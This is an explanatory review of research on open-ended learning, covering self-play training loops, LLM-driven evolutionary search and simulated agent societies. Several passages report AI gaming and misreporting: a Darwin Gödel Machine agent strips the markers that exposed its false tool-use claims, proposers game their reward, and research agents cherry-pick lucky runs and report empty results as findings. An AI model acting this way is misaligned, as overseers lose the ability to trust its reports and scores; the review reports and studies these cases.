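The developers ran these tests in a world where most random tasks are useless for training, which is where careful selection should help most. The tests don't show that regret is the best criterion for selecting tasks, since the XLand filter got much of the benefit without ever estimating regret. The experiments by Beukman and colleagues also show that selecting by regret can itself stop learning, and the doors example shows how random selection could then do better.

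### Did AdA level off after a month?

Hughes and colleagues judge that AdA was open-ended for only about a month, and they attribute this to the limits of its tasks and its network. They give no measurements of novelty to support the judgment.

The results in the AdA paper are consistent with slowing improvement, but they don't show that it had leveled off. The main agent took about five weeks to train, one for its teacher and four for AdA itself. Bauer and colleagues write that it "had not reached convergence" even then. In separate experiments on network size, they say that improvement had slowed for every size, but not that it had stopped.

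Those curves track scores on a fixed set of test tasks, relative to a version of AdA that had trained on those tasks. Gains have to slow as the scores approach the maximum. The curves don't measure whether AdA still surprises a person watching it, who might stop being surprised well before the gains slow or might still be surprised afterwards.

AdA seems to have levelled off after about a month, but its main training run also lasted about a month, so the horizon may partly reflect when the run ended. Four of the 2024 paper's eight authors had also worked on AdA, so they may well have seen things that neither paper reports. Their verdict is plausible, but the published evidence doesn't establish it.

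Their explanation has better support, since scores rose with larger networks and more varied worlds. However, AdA can't have run out of tasks. Even if every episode had been a single trial of the minimum 75 steps on a new task, 100 billion steps would have covered only 1.3 billion tasks, or about 5 per cent of the pool. But all 25 billion tasks are made from a few shapes, three colours and a handful of relations, so a person could get bored of them long before AdA had seen them all.

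### Worlds generated by a learned model

One response is to let a neural network produce the worlds. Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, turns a text description or an opening image into a 3D scene that responds to a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a DeepMind agent that can act in these scenes. The agent is built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and plays by looking at the screen and pressing keys, as a person would.

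SIMA 2 learned mostly from recordings of people playing commercial video games, followed by reinforcement learning. The team then tested it on games it hadn't trained on. In Minecraft it completed tasks of 26 of the 50 types, while its predecessor had completed tasks of only two. People new to Minecraft succeeded on about 19 per cent of a sample of these tasks at their first attempt. But the team had to use first attempts because people worked out the game within two or three tasks. SIMA 2 could also find its way to landmarks in realistic streets and countryside generated by Genie 3, although it had trained only in games and research simulators.

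The game training that gave the agent its generality also lowered its scores, by about 15 per cent on a mathematics test and 20 per cent on a science test, relative to the original Gemini model. The team consider these losses modest. Without the game training, the same Gemini model succeeded on only 3.2 per cent of tasks in the training environments.

To let SIMA 2 improve without more human recordings, the team used Gemini in two more ways. One copy proposes tasks that look achievable from the current situation, and another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts. The team first tried this with a fixed list of tasks in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never trained on. Scores rose steadily from round to round until they were above 50, the threshold for success, on every task and above human players' scores on some. In Genie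 3 scenes, the team reports gains on nearly all the training tasks and in most of the natural scenes held out from training.

The SIMA 2 team writes that such an agent "could continue to invent and learn new tasks endlessly". The ASKA result doesn't test this claim, because the list of tasks never grew and no score can exceed 100. The scores also came from Gemini, the model SIMA 2 is built on. The team had adjusted Gemini's scoring to match people's preferences on a small set of videos, but an agent that trains against a judge for long enough may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In a better test, Gemini would keep proposing tasks for months, and people would check whether the later tasks were still new and whether SIMA 2 had completed them.

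## Language models trained on tasks they set themselves

In SIMA 2's later experiments, one copy of a language model proposed the tasks and another scored the attempts. A year earlier, Hughes and colleagues had argued that a language model is not open-ended on its own, but might become so inside a loop of this kind. Their argument covers all *foundation models*, which are large networks trained on broad collections of text or images and then adapted to many uses.

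### Why a fixed dataset runs out of surprises

A foundation model typically learns from a fixed dataset. If it can learn the patterns in the data, an observer could in principle learn them too. Once the observer has learned them, only random choices remain unpredictable, such as which of two equally likely words comes next. The model then fails the novelty condition, as the flickering pixel did.

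This holds only for an observer who can model the data, and no person can remember most of the text on the internet. A model may therefore seem open-ended to people for a long time, just as Wikipedia does to a reader who keeps forgetting what they have read.

The argument also does not account for the difference between knowing some data and knowing what follows from them. A person can learn the axioms of arithmetic in an afternoon, yet mathematicians still find theorems that surprise them. If a model reasons at length before it answers, an observer who knows the same data may have to do the same work to predict the answer. So the argument is strong for an observer with unlimited computing power but weaker for a human.

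Hughes and colleagues add two qualifications. The first is that the dataset isn't really fixed, because developers periodically retrain their models on new data, including text from the models' own conversations. Some researchers warn that a model that learns from its own output can degrade, a problem called *model collapse*, but Hughes and colleagues see retraining as an opportunity, provided that the new data come from an open-ended process. The second qualification is that a model's output depends on its context, the text it receives as input. A model with fixed weights could keep recombining ideas in new ways if something outside it checked which combinations were valid.

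They also expected improvement from scaling alone, on passively collected data, to "soon plateau" short of superhuman intelligence. They accepted that the right dataset could exist, since any future superhuman system will have learned from some total body of data. But they doubted that anyone could efficiently collect it in advance, because people seldom record how they arrived at a discovery, and what counts as new depends on what has already appeared.

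### The proposer, the solver and the checker

A model can produce its own training data by acting as both a *proposer*, which writes tasks, and a *solver*, which attempts each one several times. A *checker* then decides which attempts are right. Training rewards the solver for right answers and the proposer for tasks that the solver gets right sometimes but not always. POET and XLand filtered their tasks in much the same way, but their task generators, unlike the proposer, didn't learn.

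An older method, SPIN, shows why the model has to write the questions as well as the answers. SPIN trains a model against its own previous version, with human-written responses as the standard. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the model provably converges to the distribution of the human data, so it stops improving once it matches that data.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system in which a single model proposes and solves puzzles about short computer programs. The model looks at some earlier examples and writes a new program and an input for it. The system runs the program to get the output, and rejects programs that crash, break safety rules or give different results on different runs.

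Suppose the program adds up the digits of a number, so that 47 gives 11. The system can turn this into three kinds of task:

- **Deduction:** given the program and 47, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and 11, find an input that produces it. Here 29 is as good an answer as 47.
- **Induction:** given a few pairs, such as 47 and 11 or 125 and 8, write a program that fits them.

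Running the code settles whether an answer is right, so the model can pose puzzles that it can't yet solve.

### R-Zero gained most in its first round

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to mathematical questions in ordinary language, which a computer cannot run as it would a program. It starts with two copies of one model, the Challenger and the Solver, and no human-written tasks or answers. The Solver attempts each of the Challenger's questions several times, and its most common answer is treated as correct.

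The *R-Zero* project page gives scores for the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open model. In the table below, "All tests" combines the mathematics average with three broader reasoning tests.

| Stage | 4B, mathematics | 4B, all tests | 8B, mathematics | 8B, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 27.1 | 49.2 | 34.5 |
| Questions from an untrained Challenger | 44.4 | 30.8 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
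| Round 1 | 48.1 | 34.3 | 53.4 | 37.9 |
| Round 2 | 48.4 | 34.9 | 53.8 | 38.5 |
| Round 3 | 49.1 | 34.6 | 54.7 | 38.7 |

The first round accounted for 84 per cent of the smaller model's gain in mathematics and 76 per cent of the larger model's. Later rounds each added less than a point. Round 3 added more in mathematics than round 2 did, so the later rounds hadn't clearly stopped helping, but the smaller model's average over all tests fell slightly.

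In the second row, practising on questions from an untrained Challenger produced about half of the final gain over all tests for the smaller model, and nearly half for the larger one. The project page emphasizes the jump from there to round 1, which does show that a trained Challenger produces more useful questions. But some of the early improvement may have little to do with a curriculum. These were base models, without the usual training in following instructions, and any practice may teach them to present answers in the format the tests require.

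Three rounds are too few to show whether the gains continue. *R-Diverse* (2026) ran R-Zero for longer and found that it typically levels off or gets worse after the third round, drifting back towards the untrained model's scores. The paper's own version was still improving after five rounds. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites several studies in which gains likewise stalled or reversed over many rounds.

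### Two hundred rounds with a proof checker

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer run. The solver wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, so wrong answers could not enter the training data. The solver was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which already had extensive training in Lean. The goal was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 statements, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics.

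In each round, the proposer writes a simpler, related statement for every target that the solver hasn't yet proved. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new statement. A third copy of the model, the Guide, stays fixed and scores each new statement on how relevant and how cleanly written it is.

The proposer's reward is a difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score, which runs from 0 to 1. The difficulty score is 0 if all eight attempts fail or if the statement is among the easiest 30 per cent of the batch. Otherwise it is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed.

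| New statement | Attempts that succeed | Difficulty score | Guide's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard but convoluted | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.2 | 0.175 |
| Moderate and relevant | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Beyond the solver | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Without the Guide, the convoluted statement would earn the most.

After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter version could with four tries at each. But the small model had practised on these same targets for some 200 rounds, so the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone is more informative. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run and estimated that self-play would eventually reach a 7 per cent higher solve rate.

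They also looked at the 1,346 targets that the ordinary run never proved. Self-play had proved almost 10 per cent of these after eight million attempts. (The ordinary run scored zero on them by construction, and it lasted only half as long.)

The curve they fitted is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B),

where R is the share of targets proved so far, C is the number of attempts and R₀ is the starting share. M is the number of attempts at which the curve is halfway to its ceiling A, and B sets how sharply it rises. This formula always levels off, so it can't tell us whether self-play would. With a fixed list of targets, though, some ceiling is certain, and the useful question is how high it is. For the full system the estimate is 67.1 per cent, which would leave about 1,100 targets unproved however long the run continued.

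The measure can't fall either, because a target counts forever once the solver has proved it, as a course does in ANNECS. So Bailey and colleagues also tracked how many targets the solver could prove in a fresh set of eight attempts. That number rose steadily, which means the solver wasn't just finding lucky proofs while forgetting old ones.

### How the proposer fails

Bailey and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time, and each removal caused a different kind of trouble.

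Without the Guide, the proposer eventually earned reward without helping the solver. After about four million attempts, it began proposing statements with long conclusions of the form "this or that or that". These rose to more than 80 per cent of its statements, compared with less than 10 per cent of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver had more problems of suitable difficulty than before, but learned less from them.

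The effect on the final result was modest. The estimated ceiling fell from 67.1 to 65.5 per cent, and the estimate can vary by about 1.1 points depending on which data are used in the fit. The targets mattered more. Without access to them or a Guide to score its work, the proposer produced plenty of hard problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

This last result matters for open-endedness because the version closest to a system that sets its own tasks gained nothing on the targets from doing so. The successful version was guided by a list of several thousand statements drawn from human mathematics. The free-running proposer may have taught the solver something that the targets didn't measure, but Bailey and colleagues' description of how such proposers degenerate gives little reason to expect it.

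Freezing the proposer prevented it from gaming the reward, but the solver soon mastered all the problems the proposer could generate. As useful problems dwindled, the method turned back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

Self-play can also fail because of the solver. Under a different training method, the solver's attempts at a given problem became nearly identical, so it solved most problems either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it had almost no signal to learn from, and self-play again did no better than training on the targets alone.

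### When the model marks its own work

Lean never accepts a false proof, but R-Zero's majority vote can easily pick a wrong answer. If a question has two plausible answers and the solver makes nine independent attempts, five wrong attempts are enough for the wrong answer to win.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 90% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% |
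| 40% | 27% |

Majority voting is more accurate than a single attempt only when the solver is right more than half the time. Below that, voting is less accurate, and training on the voted answers makes the wrong answer more common. The reward pushes the proposer towards questions in this range, because the solver's attempts give different answers when a question is at the edge of its ability. The labels therefore become less reliable as the questions get harder.

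*When Updating Stops Being Learning* suggests that once the solver has learned whatever the self-made data can teach it, further training may behave like *self-distillation*, in which a model copies its own outputs. The solver grows more confident in what it already tends to produce, which can look like progress for a while. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) similarly argues that a loop keeps improving only if each round contains new information that a solver with limited capacity can learn. This condition is close to the learnability half of the 2024 definition. The paper also attributes collapse to proposers that drift towards trivial or unsolvable tasks.

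Wrong labels can't explain everything, because Bailey and colleagues' proposer degenerated even with a perfect checker. The tasks may also become too narrow. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the proposer's questions stop changing early in training, around when the solver levels off, and that standard measures of diversity don't detect this. The paper suggests that this problem is harder in language than in board games, because natural-language questions have no equivalent of the check that a game's rules provide.

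The questions become less varied as the solver stops improving, but this doesn't show which causes the other. When the solver stops improving, the proposer also has less incentive to change its questions. But R-Diverse, which tries to keep the questions varied, kept improving for longer than R-Zero, which suggests that a lack of diversity is at least part of the cause.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports a systematic study of these failures, which found that training usually collapses unless the data is filtered before it enters the training set and the reward is tied to something real. The survey also describes models that converse with themselves for many turns and drift into the same few patterns whatever the starting topic.

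Most human work has no equivalent of Lean. For tasks without a single right answer, *SCOPE* (2026) uses a third copy of the original model as a judge. The proposer bases each task on a document. The judge reads the same document, writes a marking scheme and scores the solver's answer. This is a sensible way to make marking easier than answering, because the judge is given information that the solver has to search for.

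But the judge stays fixed, so a solver that improves enough may produce answers whose quality the judge can't assess. Bailey and colleagues expect the same difficulty with their Guide on the hardest problems, and suggest training it on which statements led to proofs. If the judge is trained, though, higher scores could come from better answers or from more generous marking.

### Giving the loop something outside itself

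Another way to keep the tasks fresh is to let the model interact with something it didn't create. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the proposer and solver can use a search engine, and the proposer writes questions that take different numbers of searches to answer. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for easy questions, which gives it an incentive to write questions that need more searches. *Agent0* pairs two agents built from the same base model and gives them tools. Neither system uses human-written training tasks.

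The 2024 argument applies to R-Zero but not to these designs, because a search can return a fact missing from the model's training data and a program can produce a result that nobody has seen. But the search engine doesn't identify which questions are worth asking, so the proposer can still write dull ones.

A separate question is whether training in a wider range of environments makes a language model more capable in unfamiliar ones. R-Zero offers some evidence of transfer. Its training questions were mathematical, but the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on three broader tests also rose by 3.8 points. However, the training and test items were all written questions, and R-Zero never varied the number of environments. A clean experiment would use language-model agents to repeat Bauer and colleagues' comparison between one room and 4,000 worlds.

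### The forecast of a plateau and the proofs of 2026

Progress since 2024 does not appear to have levelled off. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

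Another OpenAI result concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. Linford (2026) reported on November 12, in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, that OpenAI's AI had produced a proof and that physicists appointed by the company had affirmed the version in Lean.

Hughes and colleagues predicted a plateau for scaling alone on passive data. OpenAI credits Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and reinforcement learning is one of the routes that Hughes and colleagues recommended. The forecast may therefore have been right about a method that developers stopped relying on by itself. Astra's success can't settle this, because nobody can tell from the finished model how much each ingredient contributed. Anyone who took the forecast to mean that language models in general would soon stall was wrong.

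The proofs weaken a looser version of the argument about fixed datasets, which holds that a model can only return what people put in, because a proof that no one had found was not in the training data. They don't refute the strict version, which applies to an observer who can fully model the data. Hughes and colleagues also allowed for a model that recombines ideas under an external test of validity, which Lean provides.

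Even a long run of proofs wouldn't make a system open-ended. People chose the problem, and physicists and mathematicians had worked on Yang–Mills theory for decades before any model attempted it. A system that works through problems people have already posed resembles an Avida population earning rewards from a list, although the list in mathematics is far longer. An open-ended mathematician would also have to find new questions that other mathematicians thought worth answering.

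Under the 2024 definition, seeing earlier proofs would also have to make later ones easier to predict. A Lean certificate establishes that a theorem is true, but a reader may learn little from it about how to prove the next one. When Linford wrote, the 1,147-page written proof had not been released, so outside mathematicians couldn't yet study it. They may well learn a great deal from it later, as human players learned new ideas from AlphaGo's games.

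Evidence of open-endedness would come from a system that ran for months without anyone giving it problems and that kept and used its own results, while mathematicians recorded whether its later theorems still surprised them.

### Models doing research

Open-ended research requires choosing a direction as well as reaching a goal, and the models have done less well at choosing. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a new training technique for language models. Epoch AI, the research group behind the test, compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time on GPUs, the chips used for AI training, and no internet access.

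Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15 per cent of the human technique's gain once Owen and Bye allowed for how much it slowed training, and it seems to have done so by copying methods it had already learned. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and both write-ups presented familiar methods as new. A count of the novel ideas these agents reported would therefore have been far too high, which matters for anyone using a model as the observer of an open-ended system.

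The percentage comes from a single technique, so it is weak evidence about research in general. Newer models had probably seen the published paper in training and still failed to match it, so carrying out an idea was an obstacle as well as having one.

Epoch AI ran a broader test using its own work. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65 per cent of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee. The models were better at well-defined jobs, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with so little room for answers that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing, then reported the empty runs as an important finding about the models it was testing.

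The November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that led Epoch's general index of ability. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas. Such results go out of date quickly. Epoch had already dropped one chart-making task from the October test because a model could usually do it in one try.

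The contrast with the proofs makes sense because the tasks differ in how precisely they define success. A famous open problem comes with a precise statement and, in Lean, an exact test of success, so a model can try many approaches and keep the one that works. "Find a useful new technique" specifies much less. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a similar split in a twelve-week experiment with 936 research agents, which reliably checked claims when they ran the code but contributed few new ideas.

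Some of the repetition may come from how a run proceeds rather than from limits on what the model can think of. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that separate runs of one agent on the same task often levelled off at very different scores, and that more computation didn't close the gap. Each run stayed in its own small region of possible solutions, an "idea basin".

The remedy was to split the agent into several copies at intervals. Every copy kept the files produced so far but started with an empty conversation, and the best one continued. Across 13 research and engineering tasks, this raised the average score by 66 per cent over a single run with the same total computation, and by 44 per cent over taking the best of several separate runs. Fresh starts had helped AdA in a similar way. In both cases the agent levelled off before reaching the limit of what the same kind of network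 could do.

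## Language models in evolutionary search and simulated societies

Fork-and-Flush kept an agent's files and cleared its conversation. Evolutionary systems built on language models go further by keeping an archive of earlier results, and a new attempt can start from any of them. The model's weights usually stay fixed, unlike those of R-Zero's two models, so the archive has to hold whatever the system accumulates.

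Most of these systems repeat four steps:

1. Pick one or more earlier items from the archive, such as programs, tasks or agents.
2. Show them to a language model and ask for a changed version.
3. Test the new version with a program, another language model or both.
4. Store it if it passes, along with its score.

Avida made random changes to single instructions. A language model is trained on a great deal of human-written code, so the programs it changes usually still run, and its changes often make sense. This training speeds up the search, but it also means a "discovery" may already have been in the training data.

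### OMNI asks a model which tasks are interesting

An agent in a rich world could practise endlessly many tasks, but most are tiny variations on things it can already do. One approach is to choose tasks by *learning progress*, which is how much the agent's success rate has changed recently. Like regret, this rules out mastered and impossible tasks. But it doesn't rule out tiny variations, because an agent can also make progress at collecting seven pieces of wood instead of six.

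*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting, and divides the weight of every other task by 1,000. If one interesting task and 90 dull ones were all improving equally fast, the agent would practise the interesting one about 1 per cent of the time without the language model and 92 per cent with it.

They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The test included 15 interesting tasks, 90 dull ones that repeated them with larger numbers, and 1,023 placeholders that the agent always failed. They trained each version ten times, for 100 million steps each time. In the table, a task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20 per cent of the time.

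| How the system chose tasks | Tasks learned (of 105) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| Learning progress and the judge | 82 | 14 | 78% |

With the judge, the agent even learned more of the dull tasks, although it hardly practised them.

Zhang and colleagues also built an ideal judge by hand, and the language model did almost as well. But they had decided in advance that repeats were uninteresting, and their prompt gave the model examples of how to choose. The result shows that the model can recognise a repeat, which is much easier than recognising a promising new idea.

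In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, GPT-4 invented tasks for an agent and wrote the code to check them. The agent learned 13 tasks in a million steps, compared with 2 when the system added random tasks. However, a random task could require up to ten conditions in sequence, and most were too hard. GPT-4 may have done better mainly because its tasks were within the agent's ability.

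### OMNI-EPIC writes the environments too

Faldor and colleagues extended this idea in OMNI-EPIC, where a language model writes each environment and its reward as Python code for a physics simulator. The task generator receives a few similar tasks from the archive, both solved and failed, and describes a new one. A model turns the description into code, then a judge compares the task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it isn't interesting. Otherwise, a simulated robot trains on it, starting from the policy for the most similar solved task.

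In one run, after the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the generator generated a task with both features in one bridge. After the robot failed to push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks did not involve pushing.

The longest run lasted 200 iterations but involved no training. Faldor and colleagues instead assumed that the robot would succeed at every task. They also did five shorter runs with real training. In the one they describe in detail, the robot solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected 1.

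The OMNI-EPIC paper compares the full system with one version that had no archive and another that had no judge and no request for interesting tasks. Both alternatives produced less varied tasks, measured by how much of a two-dimensional map the tasks' text and code covered. The paper reports a p-value below 0.05, but each version ran only three times, and an exact form of the statistical test it used can't give a p-value that low with so few runs.

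In the runs with training, Faldor and colleagues' version of ANNECS, which counts only interesting tasks, was still rising at the end. They call this a "new high watermark" for the field. But a language model decides which tasks the measure counts, and OMNI-EPIC had already used a language model to filter its tasks in much the same way, which gave it an advantage over the version without that judge. The runs were also too short to rule out a later plateau.

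### AlphaEvolve and programs with a score

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve scores every program with an automatic evaluator, so it doesn't need a judge of interestingness. The user supplies the evaluator, a description of the problem and a simple starting program. Language models then alter some of the better programs in the population (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

Only correct, high-scoring programs return to the archive. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system also preserves variety. It can split the population into islands that evolve separately, or keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short program and the best long one. This makes it harder for one early success to take over.

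*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists AlphaEvolve's results in data-centre scheduling, circuit design and the low-level code for matrix multiplication. The system's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications instead of 49. Novikov and colleagues, who introduced AlphaEvolve in 2025, tested it on two problems, removing one part at a time. Results got worse each time, including when they removed the evolutionary step, so that every attempt started from the original program.

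Writing a good evaluator can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months refining their goals as AlphaEvolve's attempts exposed constraints they had overlooked. Because people set its goals, AlphaEvolve is closer to an ordinary optimiser than to an open-ended system.

Open-source systems now use the same approach. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

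### The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, each item in the archive is a complete coding agent. The system picks an agent, which analyzes its own failures and edits its own code, perhaps to add a better tool for changing files. The agent's underlying language model stays the same. If the new agent still works, the system tests it on coding tasks and adds it to the archive.

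Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Agents improved less when they could build only on the latest version or when a fixed agent wrote all the changes, so the archive and the self-editing both helped. But the benchmark is a fixed list of tasks, like Avida's list of functions, so we can't tell from this run whether the system would go on to find new kinds of problem.

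In a side experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to stop the agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that revealed the false claims.

### How coding runs flatten

A search's best score doesn't show how the search found it. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four systems: OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, which changes its search strategy during a run. Each run lasted 100 iterations on one of 16 mathematical or programming problems.

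They call the usual pattern "jackpot-then-flat". Most attempts contributed nothing to the final program. That program was typically only six edits from the starting program in mathematics and four in programming.

The median run found its best program about three-quarters of the way through in mathematics and halfway through in programming. We would expect halfway from luck alone, because the best of 100 independent attempts is equally likely to come at any point. Building on earlier successes should make the best attempt come later, as it did in mathematics. In programming, either the archive added little or the early programs were already close to the best these systems could find.

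About 30 per cent of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted. Some of this is harmless, since undoing a bad change restores old code. But a simple count of edits would make these runs look more inventive than they were. MODES has separate measures for change and novelty for the same reason.

The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Edits that changed the program's structure, made it more efficient or brought in outside software were more likely to raise the score. The finding about outside software is doubtful because this was the only category where the language model's labels did not match a person's labels well.

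A higher score can also mean that a program has adapted to the test. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 programming runs on private tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the same problem.

These results show that an archive doesn't guarantee steady accumulation, though they don't show that it is useless. Pelleriti and colleagues also cite work by Gideoni and colleagues in which simple methods matched elaborate evolutionary ones.

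### TerraLingua has no goal

*TerraLingua* starts with twenty agents, all controlled by the same language model, on a 50 by 50 grid. They use energy at every step, regain it by eating and live for at most 100 steps. They can share energy, steal it or use it to produce offspring, which inherit a slightly altered personality. The agents are not scored during a run, and the standard prompt states that they have no set goal.

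Each agent has very little memory. It can leave information behind by writing an artifact, a text of up to 500 tokens (a few hundred words) that other agents can read, edit or destroy.

Many artifacts were greetings, food locations or plans. Agents also set up energy-sharing schemes and a shared wiki. To keep the others away, one agent left a false warning that food was scarce in the south. Late in one run, some artifacts contained orders for everyone to report to a command hub, and others were manifestos for freedom written in response.

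The researchers ran eight versions of the world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. The table shows four of them.

| Version | Average length (steps) | Artifacts per agent | Highly novel artifacts | Text complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 | 0.21% | 0.68 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.6 | 0.19% | 0.73 |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 419 | 3.7 | 1.06% | 0.63 |
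| Agents can't see artifacts | 2,251 | 3.3 | 0.12% | 0.60 |

Agents encouraged to be creative neglected food and reproduction, and their populations soon died out. Agents that couldn't see artifacts survived longest but had little to build on.

To measure novelty, a Claude model compared each artifact with all earlier ones in the same run and scored it from 0 to 5. Most artifacts scored 0. One that said "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 because there were no earlier artifacts to compare it with. High scores should therefore get harder to get as a run goes on. This may partly explain why the standard world had a smaller share of highly novel artifacts than the shorter runs with plentiful food. It can't be the whole explanation, since the creative runs were even shorter.

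*TerraLingua* puts more weight on whether artifacts build on earlier ones. Another Claude model used what each agent could see and remember to infer which earlier artifacts had influenced each new one. The longest chain of influence averaged 175 steps in the standard world and 102 when food was plentiful.

When agents couldn't see artifacts, the longest chain still averaged 51. These links weren't necessarily mistakes, because ideas could spread through messages. But like a shadow run, this version shows how much ancestry the method finds when nobody can read earlier artifacts. The standard world's chains were more than three times as long, which is good evidence that its agents were building on one another's work.

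The complexity score combines rare vocabulary, compressed length, how improbable the text is under an older language model, and how deeply its sentences nest. A string of random rare words would score high on the first three, so noise can inflate part of this score, much as it inflates the length of the shortest program that outputs a text.

Complexity grew or settled at a higher level when agents could reuse artifacts, and stayed flat or soon levelled off when they couldn't. *TerraLingua* gives novelty scores only for whole runs, so they don't show whether new ideas kept arriving at a steady rate. The paper concludes that its simulated world supports open-ended cultural evolution. Its evidence for accumulation is stronger than its evidence that accumulation would continue, since complexity sometimes settled even with reuse and no run lasted beyond 3,000 steps.

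### Searching for artificial-life worlds

The same loop can search for whole worlds without a language model. Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, searched for varied behaviour in Flow-Lenia, a simulation where matter flows across a grid and carries its own local rules. The program picks a random set of measurements as a target, finds the earlier world whose measurements came closest, alters its settings and runs the new world. It stores every result, whether or not it matches the target.

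The measurements were evolutionary activity, the size of a compressed video of the run, and how evenly matter was spread at several scales. Michel and colleagues divided each measurement into five ranges and counted the combinations the search reached. It reached 576, compared with 205 for random settings, and the number was still growing. Some worlds had clumps that resembled bacterial colonies, or large patterns that seemed to feed on smaller ones.

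They then reran 40 of these worlds on grids up to six times as wide and for up to 320,000 steps. Total activity, which, like ANNECS, can't fall, rose quickly at first and much more slowly later. The largest grids had 36 times the area of the smallest, but at the end of the longest runs they had only about four times as many distinct local rules.

Some of the largest worlds also formed patterns bigger than an entire original grid, but these may be temporary. Worlds of the original size seemed to settle down within 10,000 to 40,000 steps, and Michel and colleagues note that 320,000 steps may not be enough for the largest worlds to do so.

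*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar et al., 2025) replaces hand-picked measurements with a foundation model. The model converts images of a simulation into lists of numbers, and one version of the search favours simulations whose images keep differing from all their earlier ones. This could detect features nobody thought to measure, although a change in texture might also count as novelty.

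### Can a language model judge novelty?

The best evidence for language-model judges is that they can recognise several kinds of disguised repetition. In further tests in Crafter, Zhang and colleagues made the dull tasks by combining interesting ones or rewording them, for example by changing "collect wood" to "gather wood", and the judge still helped the agent. *TerraLingua* also tells its judge to ignore differences in wording, which should reduce the reward for superficial variety.

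Unfamiliar ideas are harder for a language model to judge. Faldor and colleagues suggest that a growing archive could help the model generalise beyond human data, but they leave this for future research. They searched online for the environments OMNI-EPIC generated and didn't find the same ones, but they can't rule out that the training data contained similar environments.

If the judge is also used to steer a search, Zhang and colleagues expect that a task generator trained to raise the judge's scores would eventually find its weaknesses, much as one Darwin Gödel Machine agent found a way around its test. They suggest updating the judge with human ratings. *TerraLingua* avoids the problem by keeping its judge outside the simulation, so the agents can't adapt to its scores. But this also means the scores can't keep the agents from drifting into repetition.

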